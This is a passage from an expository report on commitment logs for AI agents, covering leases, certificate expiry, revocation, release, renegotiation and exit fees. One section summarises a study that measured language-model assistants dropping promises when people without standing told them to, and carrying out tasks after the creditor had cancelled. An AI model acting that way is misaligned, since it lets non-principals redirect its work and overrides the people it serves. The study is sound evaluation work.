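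They use the same reasoning to find promises whose dates make them worthless. For example, a hotel issues a discount coupon that expires today but is valid only for stays during spring break, which is months away. Nobody can use the coupon, and Mallya and colleagues regard such a promise as no better than a broken one. In another example, a customer rents a car on a Friday from a company that guarantees it for two days and promises a replacement if it breaks down. The company is closed at weekends, so if the car breaks down on Saturday, it is already too late to claim a replacement.

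These promises have definite end dates that the customer could have read. A fixed date makes it easy to prove when a promise ends, but the promise can still be useless. Since the fault is in the dates themselves, a log operator could check for it when registering the entry and warn the creditor.

### Leases and clocks that disagree

Engineers have long used time-limited promises to coordinate computers that may lose contact with each other. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. In their system, the property is a file on a server. A workstation keeps a copy, and the server promises not to let anyone change the original without the workstation's approval until the lease expires.

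Suppose the lease term is ten seconds. If the workstation uses the file again after five seconds, it can read its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds it has to check with the server and extend the lease. Before the server allows a change to the file, it requests approval from every leaseholder, and if one doesn't respond, it waits for that lease to expire. The server's commitment therefore ends even if a workstation has crashed and can't be reached. If the server itself crashes and loses its list of leases, it can wait for the longest term it ever granted, by which time all of them will have expired.

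The holder can't rely on a lease for its full term. Gray and Cheriton give the usable term at the holder's end as

t_c = max(0, t_s − d − ε)

where t_s is the term the server granted, d is the time the lease took to arrive and ε is an allowance for the difference between the clocks. With a ten-second term, a delay of 0.2 seconds and an allowance of 0.3 seconds, the holder can rely on the lease for 9.5 seconds. If the delay and the allowance use up the whole term, the lease is worse than none, because the server still has to wait for it to run out and the holder gets no benefit.

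If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's clock runs slow, the server may allow a change while the holder still relies on its copy. The opposite errors only make the holder renew sooner than necessary. The safe practice is for the holder to stop relying on the promise slightly before it expires and for the server to keep it until slightly after.

S and P can do the same with the offer that lapses at noon. Suppose entries take up to 20 seconds to travel between an agent and the log in either direction, and each agent's clock is within 10 seconds of the log's. P should send its acceptance by 11:59:30 on its own clock. S should wait until 12:00:30 on its own clock before it sells the hours to Q, since an acceptance registered just before noon may still be on its way to S. The log's clock determines whether P was in time, so its accuracy matters too. A margin of 30 seconds is negligible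 for a promise that lasts days, but a margin could take up most of the term of an offer that lasts a few seconds.

### Short terms or long ones

S could promise P computing time for three months and keep a right to revoke, or promise it for a week at a time and renew. Gray and Cheriton describe a file system, Andrew, that took the first approach. Its server promised to notify workstations of any change to a file, with no time limit on the promise. If a notice didn't get through, the server let the change go ahead and the workstation kept using the old copy. The workstations checked with the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last.

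Short terms avoid this problem but require renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's model of their file server, ten-second leases cut the traffic for checking copies to 10% of what it would be if workstations checked on every use. Total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended, so longer terms could reduce it only slightly. On a slower network, where a message and its reply took a tenth of a second, ten-second leases made responses 10.1% slower than unlimited leases did, and 30-second leases made them 3.6% slower. The right length thus depends on how much traffic and delay renewals add.

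Web certificates test the same choice on a much larger scale. The issuer vouches until a stated date that a key belongs to a website, and can revoke the certificate earlier. The CA/Browser Forum is cutting the maximum certificate lifetime in stages.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
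| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives the reasons for this schedule. A certificate records what was true when the issuer checked it, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to be out of date. Revocation is a poor remedy because it depends on several parties. Issuers sometimes miss deadlines for revoking bad certificates, and browsers can't always check a certificate's status quickly or correctly. By contrast, the ballot calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable". Twenty-five issuers voted for the ballot, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

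The argument about staleness carries over to a commitment log, since S can forecast its stock for next week better than for three months ahead. The argument about revocation is weaker here, because a browser has to ask a separate service whether a certificate has been revoked, whereas P can find a revocation in the same log as the promise. P is more likely to have trouble telling whether S was entitled to revoke the promise.

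Short terms also let a debtor change its practice without breaking any promise. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) describes how this nonprofit issuer will shorten the default lifetime of new certificates from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, and to 45 in February 2028. It will let the existing 90-day certificates expire, the last on 11 May 2027, without revoking any. S could raise its prices in the same way, by honouring each current term and offering the new price at renewal.

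### What short terms cost the creditor

A creditor who holds a short-term promise can't plan far ahead. If P has a three-month project and S promises hours one week at a time, S can decline to renew in week five because Q offers more. S has broken no promise, and the sale to Q passes the test, but P may be left with half-finished work and no other supplier. The website owner is usually better placed because it can get a certificate from another issuer.

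P can protect itself by asking for a right to renew. The entry might give P another week at the same price if P asks before noon on Thursday. This right is also a conditional promise, so if S firmly promises next week's hours to Q while P can still claim them, the log will contain two promises that conflict if P renews. S then loses much of the freedom that made short terms attractive, and will probably charge for it. A cheaper protection is to require S to give notice, for instance two weeks, before it stops renewing. S would have to keep enough hours free to cover the notice period.

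Renewals can also fail by accident. Let's Encrypt advises website owners to renew a certificate about two-thirds of the way through its lifetime. For a 64-day certificate, that is around day 43, which leaves three weeks to fix a fault. Asking for renewal early would also suit P, since it would have time to look elsewhere if refused.

Software can do most of the work of renewing. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that the organization originally chose 90-day certificates because the term was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. It is now comfortable with shorter terms because automation is far more common, and it already offers optional six-day certificates. However, AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained in the vote, as fearing that websites unable to automate would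 give up encrypted connections altogether. AI agents should find renewal easier than those websites do, but an agent that needs a person's approval for each new term would have the same trouble.

### End dates that only the debtor can see

The advantages of expiry disappear if P can't tell when the promise ends. Sometimes the cause is just bad drafting. Chopra and Singh describe a commitment that either of two events can create, with a deadline counted from only one of them. If the other event creates the commitment, the deadline may never start to run.

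They call a commitment *finitely expirable* if one of three things is sure to happen within a finite time of its creation: its condition comes true, the debtor performs, or the commitment expires. A commitment is sure to meet this definition if every deadline in its condition is either a fixed date or a set time after the commitment's creation, and software can check this rule from the wording alone. A similar rule for the debtor's performance also allows deadlines that count from when the condition came true, such as "within five days of payment".

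A dishonest seller can satisfy both rules and still control when its promise ends. Suppose S offers P 80 hours if P accepts before noon on Thursday and S's cluster is less than 90% busy at the time. The deadline is fixed, but only S can see how busy the cluster is. S sells 60 hours to Q on Tuesday. When P accepts on Wednesday, S replies that the cluster has been more than 90% busy since Monday, so P's acceptance has no effect. S can in effect revoke the offer in secret and choose what date to give for the revocation.

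The log's rules can prevent this by requiring that both parties be able to check any event that ends a promise, such as another log entry, a published price or a meter reading signed by a named third party. The test should count the evidence only from the time it is registered, as with a release logged late. A fixed date needs no such evidence, because the log's clock shows when it has passed.

Some entries give no definite end, such as an offer that stays open "for a reasonable time". The rules could supply a default, say seven days, or treat the offer as open until P releases S or S openly withdraws it. The second rule gives S a stronger reason to state a date, because the 80 hours would count against S's 100 for as long as the offer stayed open, and S would risk a mark for a conditional clash each time it promised another buyer more than 20 hours.

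## Revocation by the debtor and release by the creditor

To end a promise before its agreed date, one of the parties must act deliberately. In the GPU sale, P can release S from the promise of 80 hours, or S can revoke it. A release ends the duty and leaves P with no complaint, since P has given up what it was owed. A revocation is harder to judge, because the terms P accepted on Monday determine whether it is a permitted revision or an open breach.

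*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) makes cancellation subject to the commitment's own terms and to the policies of the group in which the parties deal. The group, which Singh calls the *context*, also hears disputes and may release a debtor. A release counts as neither success nor failure. In a commitment log, the context would be the log's members, acting through the log's rules or an arbitrator. They might, for example, release every seller in a city after a power failure.

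### How terms limit revocation

In Singh's view, agents need some freedom to withdraw from commitments, but arbitrary cancellation would defeat the purpose of committing. The solution is a second commitment that restricts cancellation of the first. A promise to supply 80 GPU-hours refers to no other promise, so its order is zero. A promise not to cancel it without P's consent refers to that zero-order promise, so its order is one. A rule about who may waive the need for P's consent would be of order two.

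In an earlier version of the theory, each commitment had a clause stating when the debtor could cancel it. Setting the clause to "false" made the commitment irrevocable, and setting it to "true" let the debtor withdraw at will. The clause could also require the debtor to cancel some other commitment first. Singh later moved these conditions into policies, which can cover a whole class of promises. The table applies them to Wednesday, when S revokes its promise to P and keeps its promise to Q.

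| Rule that P accepted on Monday | S's revocation on Wednesday |
|---|---|
| S may not revoke | Open breach |
| S may revoke at any time | Permitted |
| S may revoke until noon on Tuesday | Open breach |
| S may revoke only after revoking every later order | Open breach, because Q's order still stands |

The last rule protects early buyers best, because S can't drop P to serve a customer who came later. Terms can also let S withdraw for a fee. If neither the entry nor the log's rules cover revocation, the safer default is that S needs P's release, since P could not have planned for a right that nobody mentioned.

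A right to revoke also affects Tuesday's test. If S may withdraw from its deal with P at any time, it can supply Q and still stay within the terms it gave P, so the two promises are compatible. The right works like a condition that S controls, and P can allow for it in the price. But suppose the right ends at noon on Tuesday, and S promises Q 60 hours at ten o'clock. If S hasn't withdrawn by noon, both promises become firm, and the log should include a note that they clash. If S takes Q's order at one o'clock instead, the test flags the conflict immediately. In the examples below, S has no right to withdraw from its deal with P.

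### Whose word can release an agent

Suppose S receives a message on Wednesday saying that P no longer needs the 80 hours. S is free if P sent it, but still owes the hours if one of Q's employees did. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues call the power to release someone from a promise *standing*, and test whether language models respect it.

Under their rule, the people with standing over a promise are the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide about it, and anyone the operator's policy allows to release it. Seniority alone gives no standing, so a manager can't release a promise made to a subordinate unless the policy allows it. A junior colleague can release the promise if the creditor has put that colleague in charge of it, but may have no say over the assistant's next promise.

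The experiment uses a scripted workplace chat. Someone asks a shared assistant to do a task once a condition is met, such as ordering 12 monitor arms when the supplier's quote comes in. The assistant's promise is the same in every version. In most versions, someone then cancels the request, either directly or with a hint. After either one or twenty more messages, the chat shows an automated notice that the condition has been met, and the researchers check whether the assistant performs the task.

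In some versions, the assistant should do more than obey or ignore the speaker. If a colleague reports that the creditor has cancelled, the assistant should ask the creditor. If a colleague says the task has become impossible, the assistant should check. If the creditor cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead, the assistant should do nothing, because the colleague has no power to restore the promise.

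Wei and colleagues combined these 15 situations with two workplace policies (one with the rule and one without it), the two delays, eight kinds of task and three wordings, which makes 1,440 episodes. They used two kinds of task to tune their prompts and reported results for the other six, or 1,080 episodes.

They measured two errors. In an *unauthorised release*, the assistant drops a promise because someone without standing told it to. In an *override*, it carries out a promise after someone with standing has released it. An assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the first error and always make the second, so either score alone would be misleading. The table shows results under the silent policy.

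| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Dropped it without asking, on the word of someone without standing | Carried it out after the creditor cancelled directly | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead after all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 8% | 72% |
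| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% | 8% |

The third column covers colleagues and bots, and hints as well as direct cancellations. When a colleague cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. These figures overstate the effect of the colleague's words, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. All of Sol's 17% came from one flawed task, which asked it to post an announcement but didn't include the text. Sol asked for the text, got no useful answer and never posted.

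Qwen3.5-9B usually failed in the opposite way. It acknowledged the creditor's cancellation, then performed the task a few turns later when the notice arrived. It had lost track of the cancellation rather than disputing it. Turning on the model's step-by-step reasoning cut how often it overrode creditors and their delegates from 67% to 33%. When no policy was stated, though, reasoning also made the model more likely to obey people without standing.

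Stating the rule in the assistant's instructions helped the larger models most. Qwen3.8-27B handled 63% of runs correctly, up from 35%, and Sol handled 81% correctly, up from 50%. Qwen3.5-9B still overrode releases in 62% of runs, and GPT-6 Luna's rate rose from 21% to 49%.

To find out why the rule didn't stop overrides, the researchers gave the models an accurate note of each open promise and the person it was owed to. This reduced unauthorised release in most models, but Gemma's override rate rose from 53% to 74%, because the note still described the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. Adding a line that recorded the release lowered Gemma's rate to 32%. A commitment log therefore has to record who each promise is owed to and whether it is still owed.

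### A ledger the agent keeps

A working assistant has nobody to supply accurate notes, so Wei and colleagues also had the models keep their own. One tool added a promise to a ledger, along with the name of the person it was owed to. Another changed the promise's status to open, released, done or on hold, and could also record who had caused the change. The assistant saw its ledger after every new message. Its instructions were to record every promise and every change, but they didn't specify who could release a promise. The researchers wrote the first entry themselves. They left Sol out of this test because it had no overrides to correct.

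| Model | Override, without and with the ledger (silent policy) | Ledger wrongly recorded a release, without and with the stated rule | Correct runs under the stated rule, without and with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 6% | 67%, 46% | 44%, 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, 4% | 84%, 14% | 59%, 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, 24% | 85%, 68% | 35%, 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 0% | 77%, 1% | 63%, 73% |
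| GPT-6 Luna | 21%, 0% | 42%, 0% | 49%, 83% |

The ledger almost eliminated override in every model but Llama, which recorded releases and then often ignored them. But without the stated rule, the models also recorded promises as "released" when somebody without standing had spoken, and then acted on those mistaken entries. Gemma's rate of unauthorised release, after subtracting the promises it would have dropped anyway, rose from 11% to 55%. Combining the ledger with the rule gave the best results for all five models, though only Luna's improvement over the rule alone was clearly larger than chance.

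In this artificial setting, the researchers scripted every message in English, only the creditor answered questions, and most conditions had a single run per episode. The assistant also had nothing to gain by dropping a promise, whereas S has a better offer from Q. The study shows how an agent can misjudge a release by accident, but it provides little evidence about how often an agent would invent one for profit.

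Even so, the false entries show that an agent's own note of a release is weak evidence. A shared log can require P, or somebody P named in an earlier signed entry, to sign the release. If S misreads a message and sells P's hours to Q, the log will contain no valid release, and the test will flag the sale. The same rule should apply to restoring a promise. Once P has released S, a third party can't revive the duty, and S has to make a new promise, which the test checks like any other.

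### A portable revocation statement

S can revoke without P's signature, so the log has to show exactly what S revoked and when. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026), submitted to the IETF in July, describes a draft format for this kind of record. The format is meant for withdrawing an agent's permission to act, but much of it would also work for withdrawing promises between agents. Each statement is a small signed file that the recipient can check offline.

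The revocation statement identifies its target by type, identifier and a hash of the permitted action. The hash matters because an issuer might reuse an identifier. Suppose S revoked order 17, which was for 80 hours, and later issued a new order 17 for 40. If the revocation gave only the number, somebody could use it against the new order too. The statement also gives the revoker's name, the time of revocation and, optionally, a reason. The recipient runs nine checks and rejects the statement if any fails.

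1. The version label is correct.
2. The file has exactly the prescribed fields, with none missing or added.
3. The type, identifier and hash match the permission that the recipient holds.
4. The recipient had already linked the revoker's name to a public key, obtained separately.
5. The key's identifier matches that key.
6. The statement includes a properly written revocation time.
7. That time is no later than the moment of the check.
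8. The signature is valid under the key the recipient already had.
9. The signature covers the fields as they now stand, so nobody has edited them since.

A revocation statement that passes verification shows that the revoker signed it, but not that the revoker had the right to revoke. Schrock leaves that question to the recipient, who decides in advance whose revocations to honour. In a commitment log, the terms of the promise would determine who has that right.

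The format also cannot show that a permission is still valid. If P holds no revocation statement, S may never have signed one, or may have signed one without sending it. Searching even a large collection can show only that it contains no valid revocation. Schrock therefore treats "not revoked" as a separate claim that needs recent evidence from a trusted source, while a revocation that has taken effect counts no matter how old it is.

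If, under a commitment log's rules, a revocation has no effect until the log registers it, P can read the log up to the latest checkpoint and establish that S had not revoked by then. To do this, P, or an auditor acting for it, needs every entry that could affect the promise. Inclusion proofs are not enough, because each one shows only that a particular entry is present.

The weak point for commitment logs is that the revoker states the revocation time. The checks reject future times but accept any past time, so a cancellation that S signed on Wednesday but dated Monday would pass all nine checks. This is another reason for a log to use the registration time.

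### When a revocation comes too late

Schrock also covers the case where somebody revokes a permission just as an agent is using it. For one class of permissions, the software must decide in a single indivisible step whether the revocation or the use came first. If the revocation came first, the software refuses the action. If the agent had already claimed the permission, the software records the revocation as late. A late revocation blocks future use, but nobody may relabel the earlier action as never begun. If the software can't tell which came first, it must refuse or report the result as undetermined, and it may not infer the order from clock times alone.

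An outside system may already have acted by the time permission is revoked. For example, a payment may have left the bank, and withdrawing permission doesn't bring it back. Schrock therefore keeps revocation separate from disputes and remedies, so a valid revocation does not decide who is liable or reverse any effect. The same reasoning supports the test's rule that Wednesday's revocation leaves Tuesday's flag in place.

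The available software doesn't yet implement the draft's single-step rule. Schrock reports that three implementations of the basic checks agree, but one team maintains all of them. A development version can record claims in the required way, but it doesn't yet verify a revocation statement and determine whether it came before or after a claim in the same step.

### Signing, registration or receipt

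A revocation could take effect when S signs it, when the log registers it, or when P receives it. Suppose S signs a withdrawal at 09:00 on Tuesday, the log registers it at 11:00, and P receives it at 13:00. The withdrawal is an open breach under any of these rules. Whether S also equivocated depends on which rule applies and when S promised 60 hours to Q.

| S's promise to Q registered at | Effective on signing | Effective on registration | Effective on receipt |
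|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| 12:00 | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| 14:00 | No flag | No flag | No flag |

English courts had to decide whether messages sent by post took effect when sent or when received. Australian Contract Law's *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* summarises an 1880 case in which a seller posted an offer on 1 October and a letter revoking it on 8 October. The buyer received the offer on 11 October and telegraphed an acceptance the same day, and the revocation arrived on 20 October. The court held that a revocation must reach the other party to be effective, so the seller was bound. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* explains that the acceptance took effect when the buyer sent it, but that this postal rule doesn't apply to a revocation.

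Suppose similarly that, in the GPU sale, S offers P 80 hours and signs a withdrawal at 09:00 on Tuesday. At 10:00, S promises Q 60 hours. P accepts at 10:30, unaware of the withdrawal, which reaches P at 13:00. If signing were enough to revoke the offer, P's acceptance would fail and S would owe only the 60 hours promised to Q. Under the rule in *Byrne*, P's acceptance binds S, which owes 140 hours in total. The test would mark the promise to Q as a conditional clash at 10:00 and add a note at 10:30 that both promises were due.

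*Dickinson v Dodds* (1876) shows that notice of revocation can also come from someone other than the person who made the offer. On a Wednesday in June 1874, John Dodds offered to sell George Dickinson property for £800 and said the offer would stay open until nine o'clock on Friday. On Thursday, Dodds contracted to sell it to Thomas Allan instead. That afternoon, a Mr Berry told Dickinson that Dodds had been offering or agreeing to sell to Allan. Dickinson left a written acceptance with Dodds's mother-in-law, who forgot to pass it on. At about seven on Friday morning, Berry and then Dickinson tried to give Dodds copies at Darlington station, but Dodds said it was too late.

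Lord Justice James held that there was no contract. Dickinson had given nothing in return for the promise to keep the offer open, so Dodds was free to withdraw it at any time before a complete acceptance. Dodds didn't need to say "I withdraw", because Dickinson already knew about the sale as clearly as if Dodds had told him.

A log that followed *Dickinson* would be more lenient toward S. Suppose S's offer to P is open until noon on Tuesday. S sells 60 hours to Q at ten, P hears about it from Q at eleven, and P then accepts. Under *Dickinson*, S would owe P nothing. If the log required notice from S itself, S would be bound by both deals, for a total of 140 hours.

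The log should require S's own signed entry, because it does not record when P heard a rumour and an auditor could not verify the timing. A rule based on rumours would also let S escape an offer by making a conflicting sale, since news of Q's order would free S from the offer it conflicted with. In both cases, nobody had yet accepted the offer. After acceptance, notice alone does not entitle the debtor to withdraw, and an auditor still has to check the terms.

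Signing is the worst rule in the table for a log because only S knows when it signed. Receipt is fairest to P but hard to prove, and P could delay a withdrawal by not reading its messages. Registration is easy to prove, but P might act in the minutes before it sees the entry.

Under a practical rule, a revocation takes effect a fixed interval after registration, say five minutes, and every creditor agrees to check the log at least that often. The withdrawal registered at 11:00 would take effect at 11:05 whether or not P had read it. If S sold to Q at 11:03, the test would flag the sale. If the withdrawal concerned an open offer, an acceptance registered at 11:03 would still bind S. An auditor can apply this rule using only the log, and P gets the warning that the court in *Byrne* thought necessary. P's release of S can take effect on registration, because P already knows about it and S loses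 nothing by learning of it a little late.

### What the creditor must be able to see

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, argue that a creditor must be able to observe not only a revocation but every event that changes a commitment's status. These include its creation and anything that brings about its condition or the promised act, or makes either impossible. They also require that a creditor who can tell that a commitment exists be able to tell whether the debtor performed it, the debtor violated it, or it expired.

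When a customer pays at a shop counter and the shopkeeper hands over the goods, both see the whole exchange. If a courier delivers the goods to the customer's home instead, the shopkeeper can't see whether they arrived. The sale and the delivery might each be easy for the people present to check, but the combined arrangement isn't. The proposed remedy is a statement by the courier, such as a tracking update, with the courier held accountable if it is false.

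Both parties must be able to check any event that ends a promise, and this rule should therefore also cover events that give S a right to revoke. If S may withdraw when its cluster loses power, the terms should specify on Monday whose signed statement will prove a power cut. Otherwise, S could look for a friendly witness after deciding to withdraw.

Baldoni and colleagues also count a cancellation as a violation if the commitment's condition has already come true. S's promise to P has no condition, so any cancellation by S would be a violation under this rule. If S had promised the hours on condition that P paid by Thursday, and P had not yet paid, a cancellation on Wednesday would not be a violation. Letting S cancel until P pays is a reasonable default, but the parties should be free to agree on other terms. P could have a good reason to want stricter ones, for example if it had to arrange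 a loan before paying.

### Revoking a key or an identity

S may also have to revoke its signing key, for example if somebody steals it. Revocation warns others not to trust new signatures made with that key, but it should not end the promises S made while the key was good. Otherwise, any debtor could escape everything it owed by reporting a lost key.

| What the log records | Whether S still owes P 80 hours |
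|---|---|
| S revokes the promise to P | No, though P may have a claim for breach |
| S revokes its signing key | Yes |
| The agent's identity is revoked | Yes, if the entry names an organisation that must perform |

*witnessd Revocation* (Condrey, 2026), a draft for signed evidence records, has separate procedures for an author revoking a record and for a compromised key. An author revokes a record by signing a statement with the key that signed the original. A commitment log needs the same separation, because a thief who can sign new promises as S can also sign revocations of the old ones. S could register a backup key in advance and use it to report the theft.

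In *Revocation in OpenPGP*, a draft about a long-established standard for signing and encrypting messages, Gillmor and Gallagher (2025) describe the standard's methods for revoking keys as imperfect and not fully understood, and warn that some don't work at all in certain contexts. These problems are another reason not to make whether a promise still holds depend on the status of a key.

Suppose S revokes its key on Wednesday and says that a thief made Tuesday's promise to Q. According to the log, the key was still valid when Q received the promise, so Q had good reason to rely on it. The flag should stay, with S's explanation attached, and an auditor can correct it if evidence of the theft turns up. Promises registered after the revocation should not count as S's, and the operator can refuse them.

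An agent's identity can outlast its keys. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft for logging agents' identities, gives each agent a permanent founding document and uses a hash of it as the agent's identifier. The agent may also have a renewable certificate, which the draft recommends replacing every 90 days. The log must accept records of an identity's creation, revocation, suspension, reinstatement and deprecation, but logging the revocation of certificates is optional. The platform that governs the agent signs every entry, so the agent can't add entries itself.

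None of these events concerns a promise. If the platform revokes S's identity on Wednesday, P learns that S may no longer act, but not who will supply the 80 hours on Friday. A commitment entry should therefore name the organisation behind the agent as the debtor and the agent as its signatory. The test should also add up promises by organisation. Otherwise, S's owner could retire S with 80 hours outstanding, start a new agent with an empty record, and sell the same hours again without being flagged.

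## Renegotiating and superseding a commitment

Revocation and release both end a promise without replacing it, but often the parties want to continue on different terms. P may find that it needs only half its computing time, or S may lose some machines and ask to deliver less. If both agree to the change, neither has broken a promise. The log then has to record that both agreed, what they changed, and which entry is now in force.

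Suppose P is paying $200 for its 80 GPU-hours, and on Monday night S and P agree to halve both figures. One entry can record the change.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Order 17, from S to P |
| Version | 2 |
| Entry it replaces | Version 1, with that entry's hash |
| Changed terms | 40 GPU-hours on Friday instead of 80, for $100 instead of $200 |
| Applies from | Registration |
| Reason | P has a smaller job to run |
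| Lapses unless registered by | 23:00 on Monday |
| Signatures | S and P, each covering all the fields above |

The hash ties P's consent to one exact entry, so S can't attach P's signature to a different order. The deadline stops S from keeping a signed draft and registering it on Thursday, after the parties have agreed on something else. Version 1 stays in force until both have signed and registered the change. Letia and Groza, in *Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments*, model agents' promises on contract law and treat a late acceptance as a counter-offer, which the other side may accept or ignore. If P asks for 50 hours instead of 40, that is also only a new proposal.

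S and P could instead log a release of the 80 hours and then a new promise of 40. But between the two entries P is promised nothing, and S could sell all 100 hours to Q. A single entry removes the old promise from the list of commitments in force and adds the new one at the same moment, so the test counts 40 hours, not zero or 120.

The test has to be applied to changes as well as to new promises, because a change can increase what S owes. If S and P raise their agreement back to 80 hours after Q has bought 60, S again owes 140 hours. P's consent doesn't fix this, because Q never agreed to share.

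### Changes made under pressure

Two valid signatures don't prove that both parties agreed willingly. Suppose S tells P on Thursday evening that it will supply nothing on Friday unless P accepts 40 hours for the full $200. No other supplier can replace S overnight, so P signs.

The common law once dealt with such cases through the pre-existing duty rule. A party that promised only what it already owed gave nothing in return for the other party's concession, so the concession wasn't binding. The rule also made honest changes unenforceable. *How to Create a Calamity* (2007), a law review article, argues that the drafters of the Uniform Commercial Code were right to drop it. The Code is a model law that US states have adopted for commercial deals. Its Article 2, which covers sales of goods, lets parties change a contract without giving anything in return.

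The drafters replaced the rule with a test of good faith. Under the official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a change that one party extorts without a legitimate commercial reason has no effect. The version in CALI's *Official Comments to Article 2* adds that a token payment doesn't make a bad-faith change valid, and that merchants may sometimes need an objectively demonstrable reason for a change. Computing time is probably a service, not a good, so Article 2 might not govern S and P, but a log's members could adopt the same test.

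The *Sales and Leases Outline*, a legal study aid, lists threatening to break the contract as a common example of bad faith, but not merely insisting on one's existing rights. By that standard, S's threat on Thursday was in bad faith. If the contract had let S withdraw for a fee, S could have told P to accept 40 hours or take the fee, which would have been hard bargaining within its rights.

A log can't record a threat that S made by telephone, but it can make the threat easier to investigate. The "reason" field requires S to give an explanation when the change is registered. If S blames broken machines, P can ask for the cluster's signed fault report. The log's rules could also give P a week to contest any change registered within a day of delivery. If an arbitrator then found the change void, S would have owed P the full 80 hours all along, and an auditor would need to rerun the test on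 anything S sold in the meantime.

Parties can also agree that only a signed document may change their contract. New York's version of the Code used to refer to a "signed writing", but since June 2026 it has also covered any "other signed record", according to the New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver*. The Maine Legislature's *Modification, rescission and waiver* has the same wording. A signed log entry fits "other signed record" much better than "writing".

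An attempted change that lacks the required form can still operate as a waiver, under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-209*. The party that gave the waiver can retract it for the future with reasonable notice, unless the other party has relied on it so much that retracting it would be unjust. Suppose P sends S an unsigned message on Monday night saying that 40 hours will do, and S then sells 60 to Q. A court might not let P insist on 80 hours. The log still shows 140 hours on Tuesday and flags the sale, and S can attach the message to explain it, as it could with a release that P gave by telephone.

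Requiring both parties to consent to a change protects only those two parties. Firms sometimes make contracts to influence a third party, for instance by borrowing in a way that commits them to produce aggressively against a rival. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) shows that such a commitment can lose its force because the firm and its lender may renegotiate it. This can happen when both know the same facts, but generally not when one knows more than the other. Similarly, a rival seller might see in the log that S has promised P cheap hours for three months and decide not to compete for P's business, but S and P can cancel that promise the next day. An outsider who needs the promise to last should ask S to make a separate promise to the outsider, so that S can't change the terms without the outsider's signature.

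### Changing who owes the hours

In law, *novation* is the replacement of one contract by a new one with the consent of everyone involved, often so that a new debtor can take over from the old one. It differs from delegation, in which the original debtor can still be held responsible. In Letia and Groza's account, the debtor must tell the creditor about a delegation, and if the new debtor fails, the creditor may treat the failure as a breach by the original debtor.

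Suppose T, another seller, takes over P's 80 hours.

| Change | Who must agree | Who answers to P if the hours don't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| S delegates to T | S and T | T or S, as P chooses |
| Novation | S, T and P | T only |

The difference affects what S can sell. After a novation, all of S's 100 hours are free. After a delegation, S still owes P 80 hours but can count on T to supply them, so a sale of 60 hours to Q passes the test but depends on T delivering. An entry that only names T as the new supplier doesn't show which the parties meant. The log should treat it as a delegation unless P has signed, because P accepted S as its debtor and may know nothing about T.

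### Leaving for a price fixed in advance

Renegotiation takes time, and P may refuse. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes that the parties set the fees for leaving in the original contract. A levelled commitment contract specifies the work, the price, and separate leaving fees for the buyer and the seller. Either side can leave by paying its fee to the other. The size of the fee determines how binding the contract is, from no commitment at zero to an ordinary binding contract when the fee is very high.

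Suppose S has a $200 contract with P, with an exit fee of $40. Q then offers S $260. If S dropped the contract, P would lose $30 because it would have to buy from a more expensive supplier. This example ignores any hours that S has left over.

| | S keeps its deal with P | S pays the fee and serves Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S receives | $200 | $260 − $40 = $220 | +$20 |
| P's position | $0 | $40 − $30 = $10 | +$10 |

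Both are better off, and neither had to persuade the other when S left. This result depends on the fee covering P's loss. If P would lose $70, S would still gain $20 by leaving, but P would be $30 worse off and the two together would lose $10. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that an exit sometimes lowers the parties' combined payoff.

They offer these contracts as an alternative to listing every event that might change the deal. Such lists are weak because nobody can foresee every event, the combinations multiply quickly, and a party may lie about an event that only it can observe. With an exit fee, S needn't prove that its machines failed or that Q made an offer. An auditor needs only the original terms, S's exit entry and proof of payment. The fee can also rise over time, because losing its hours on Thursday night could ruin P's project, while losing them on Monday would only be a nuisance.

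Two of the advantages that Sandholm and Lesser list involve conduct that the feasibility test flags when a commitment has no exit terms. An agent can make mutually exclusive offers to several others at once and back out of all but one. It can also make commitments without checking whether it can perform them all, and leave some later if it turns out to be overcommitted.

With exit terms, S's promise to P is in effect "80 hours or $40". S can keep it and still supply Q, so the test should allow the sale to Q. But the test must then also consider whether S can pay its exit fees. If S sells all of its 100 hours to each of ten buyers, with a $40 exit fee in every contract, it can serve one and pay $360 to the other nine. The test should flag S if S doesn't have the $360. Even if it does, each buyer would want to know about the other nine before agreeing to so low a fee. Sandholm and Lesser's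 analysis assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to receive a better offer, and these buyers would badly misjudge this unless they could read the log.

### Why each side may wait for the other

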